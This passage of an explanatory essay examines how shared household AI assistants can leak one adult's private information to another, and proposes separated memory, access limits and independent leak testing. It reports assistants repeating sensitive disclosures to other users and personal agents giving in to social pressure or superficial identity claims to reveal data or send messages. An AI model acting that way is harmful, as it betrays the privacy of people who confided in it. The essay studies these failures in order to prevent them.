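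Xiong and colleagues tested no Claude model, although they used Claude Fable 5 to write the cases. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, both of which came out in September. These newer models may do better, but that needs testing, because the models that gave the best answers in this benchmark weren't always the best at staying quiet.

### When the household shares a memory

The assistant can also reveal Ben's secret without anyone asking about him. Suppose Ana wants a menu for Saturday's dinner party, and the assistant, trying to help, suggests alcohol-free drinks "since Ben is cutting down". Taheri and colleagues describe a case where someone mentions a diagnosis while asking about a medicine, and the assistant brings it up again when planning dinner. That is awkward for a person who lives alone, and much worse if somebody else is planning the dinner.

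People often don't know what an assistant has remembered. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked. Thirty-five percent of the users had health-related information in memory. An assistant could therefore store information about Ben's drinking even if he never asked it to.

Part of the cause is that developers built these assistants for one person at a time. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when more people become involved. They explain that the standard conversation format for language models has a single "user" role for whatever a human says. Ana and Ben are therefore the same user unless the developer adds a way to tell them apart.

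The studies in the review describe several kinds of leak:

- People who shared an account could read each other's prompts and the assistant's answers. Some users deleted their history or moved to a private account, and private questions about a disagreement could become ammunition in it.
- A shared voice assistant could repeat one person's sensitive disclosure to the next person who asked.
- Models revealed more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one ones.
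- Deleting or restricting an item in a shared memory didn't always remove it for every user.
- Two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but it kept their data in a common temporary store that didn't distinguish between them.

The last of these is a warning to makers who think separate profiles are enough. Ana and Ben could each have their own login, voice profile and greeting while the underlying software stores all their information in one place.

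Chen and colleagues counted 118 risks across the studies. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of them, only proposed one for another 70, and offered nothing for the remaining 16. Only six of the risks arose in households and families, compared with 31 in workplaces and other organisations, so much of this evidence comes from people who don't live together. Because the review included only studies that described a risk, these numbers can't show how often assistants leak information.

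The most relevant remedy is to separate private from shared memory. The shopping list, the thermostat and the children's timetable belong in shared memory, while what the assistant noticed about Ben belongs in a store that the software opens only for him. When Ana speaks, the model would receive only the shared memory and her private memory. This is far safer than giving the model everything and telling it to be discreet, because a model can't repeat what it never received. It would also make the standing policy easier to keep, because the model would answer Ana from the same information whether or not Ben had been drinking.

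Other researchers have tried filtering out sensitive details before the assistant stores them, and checking a person's permissions before it retrieves anything. Chen and colleagues found no tests of whether these protections work in shared spoken conversation when nobody has said that something is secret. They also found no tests of whether a system can stop someone with a similar voice from posing as the information's owner. A 15-year-old whose voice has broken may sound a lot like his father, so a voice match should never be enough to open Ben's private store. The assistant should ask for his phone or a PIN.

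Separate stores protect Ben from Ana but not from the company that runs them. Taheri and colleagues found that people judged a disclosure differently depending on whether they were thinking of the patient, uncritical assistant or of the company behind it. In a survey they cite, 60 percent of respondents would prefer an AI to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Among disabled respondents, only 17 percent would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. In its message to Ben, the assistant promises that it hasn't told anyone. That is true only in a narrow sense if the recordings behind the message are stored on the maker's servers. The maker should therefore keep the finding in the home and delete it once it is out of date.

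### What Ana must not be able to change

All of this fails if the account holder can switch it off for one person, and many account holders probably would if the choice were theirs alone. *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (Luria, Zheng and colleagues) describes a parent who wanted parenting advice only when she asked for it, but wanted to know immediately if her teenager drank beer. Both wishes are understandable, but between two adults the same arrangement would mean privacy for the one who holds the password and reports on the other.

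Ana should keep the powers that affect the whole household equally. She can unplug the speaker, turn off its microphone, or stop it from noticing signs about anyone, as long as the assistant tells the other adults that she has done so. She and Ben can also set the rules for what they hear about their children. But the following should be beyond her reach, and beyond Ben's if he held the account:

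- Reading another adult's private messages, voice commands or memory, including through a backup, an export or a request to customer support.
- Turning off private messages for one adult and leaving them on for the others.
- Exempting herself from the standing policy, or changing the reply it gives.
- Asking the assistant to watch a particular adult.
- Resetting another adult's PIN, replacing their voice profile or changing their nominated contact.
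- Switching off the exceptions for danger.

The first item matters most if the person with the password is violent. It also means that if Ana closes the account, the software should delete Ben's private store rather than give it to her.

Only the maker can enforce these limits day to day, and it should do so in the software that controls access, leaving the language model no discretion. If only Ben's phone holds the key to his private store, Ana can't get in by persuading the assistant, and a helpful support employee can't open it either. Assistants are vulnerable to persuasion. Chen and colleagues describe long-running personal agents that accepted superficial signs of identity as proof of ownership, or gave in to social pressure to look up information and send messages.

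A maker also has a reason to weaken the limits, because Ana pays the bill. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check them. An independent laboratory could simulate pairs of households that are identical except that the assistant in one has a finding about Ben. Testers would play Ana, ask about him in every way they could think of, and then guess which household had the finding. They would be right about half the time if the assistant gave nothing away. Being right 70 times in 100 would mean it was leaking information, even if it never mentioned wine.

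Regulators could help enforce such a test. A company that promises each adult a private channel at installation and then lets the account holder read it has misled its customers, and consumer protection authorities in many countries can already act against that. Ben would struggle to bring a complaint, since he would first have to find out that Ana had read his messages. The assistant should therefore show each adult a record of every attempt to open their private store.

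These limits can't stop Ana from hiding a cheap recorder in the kitchen. They only ensure that the assistant Ben talks to every day won't secretly monitor him for her.
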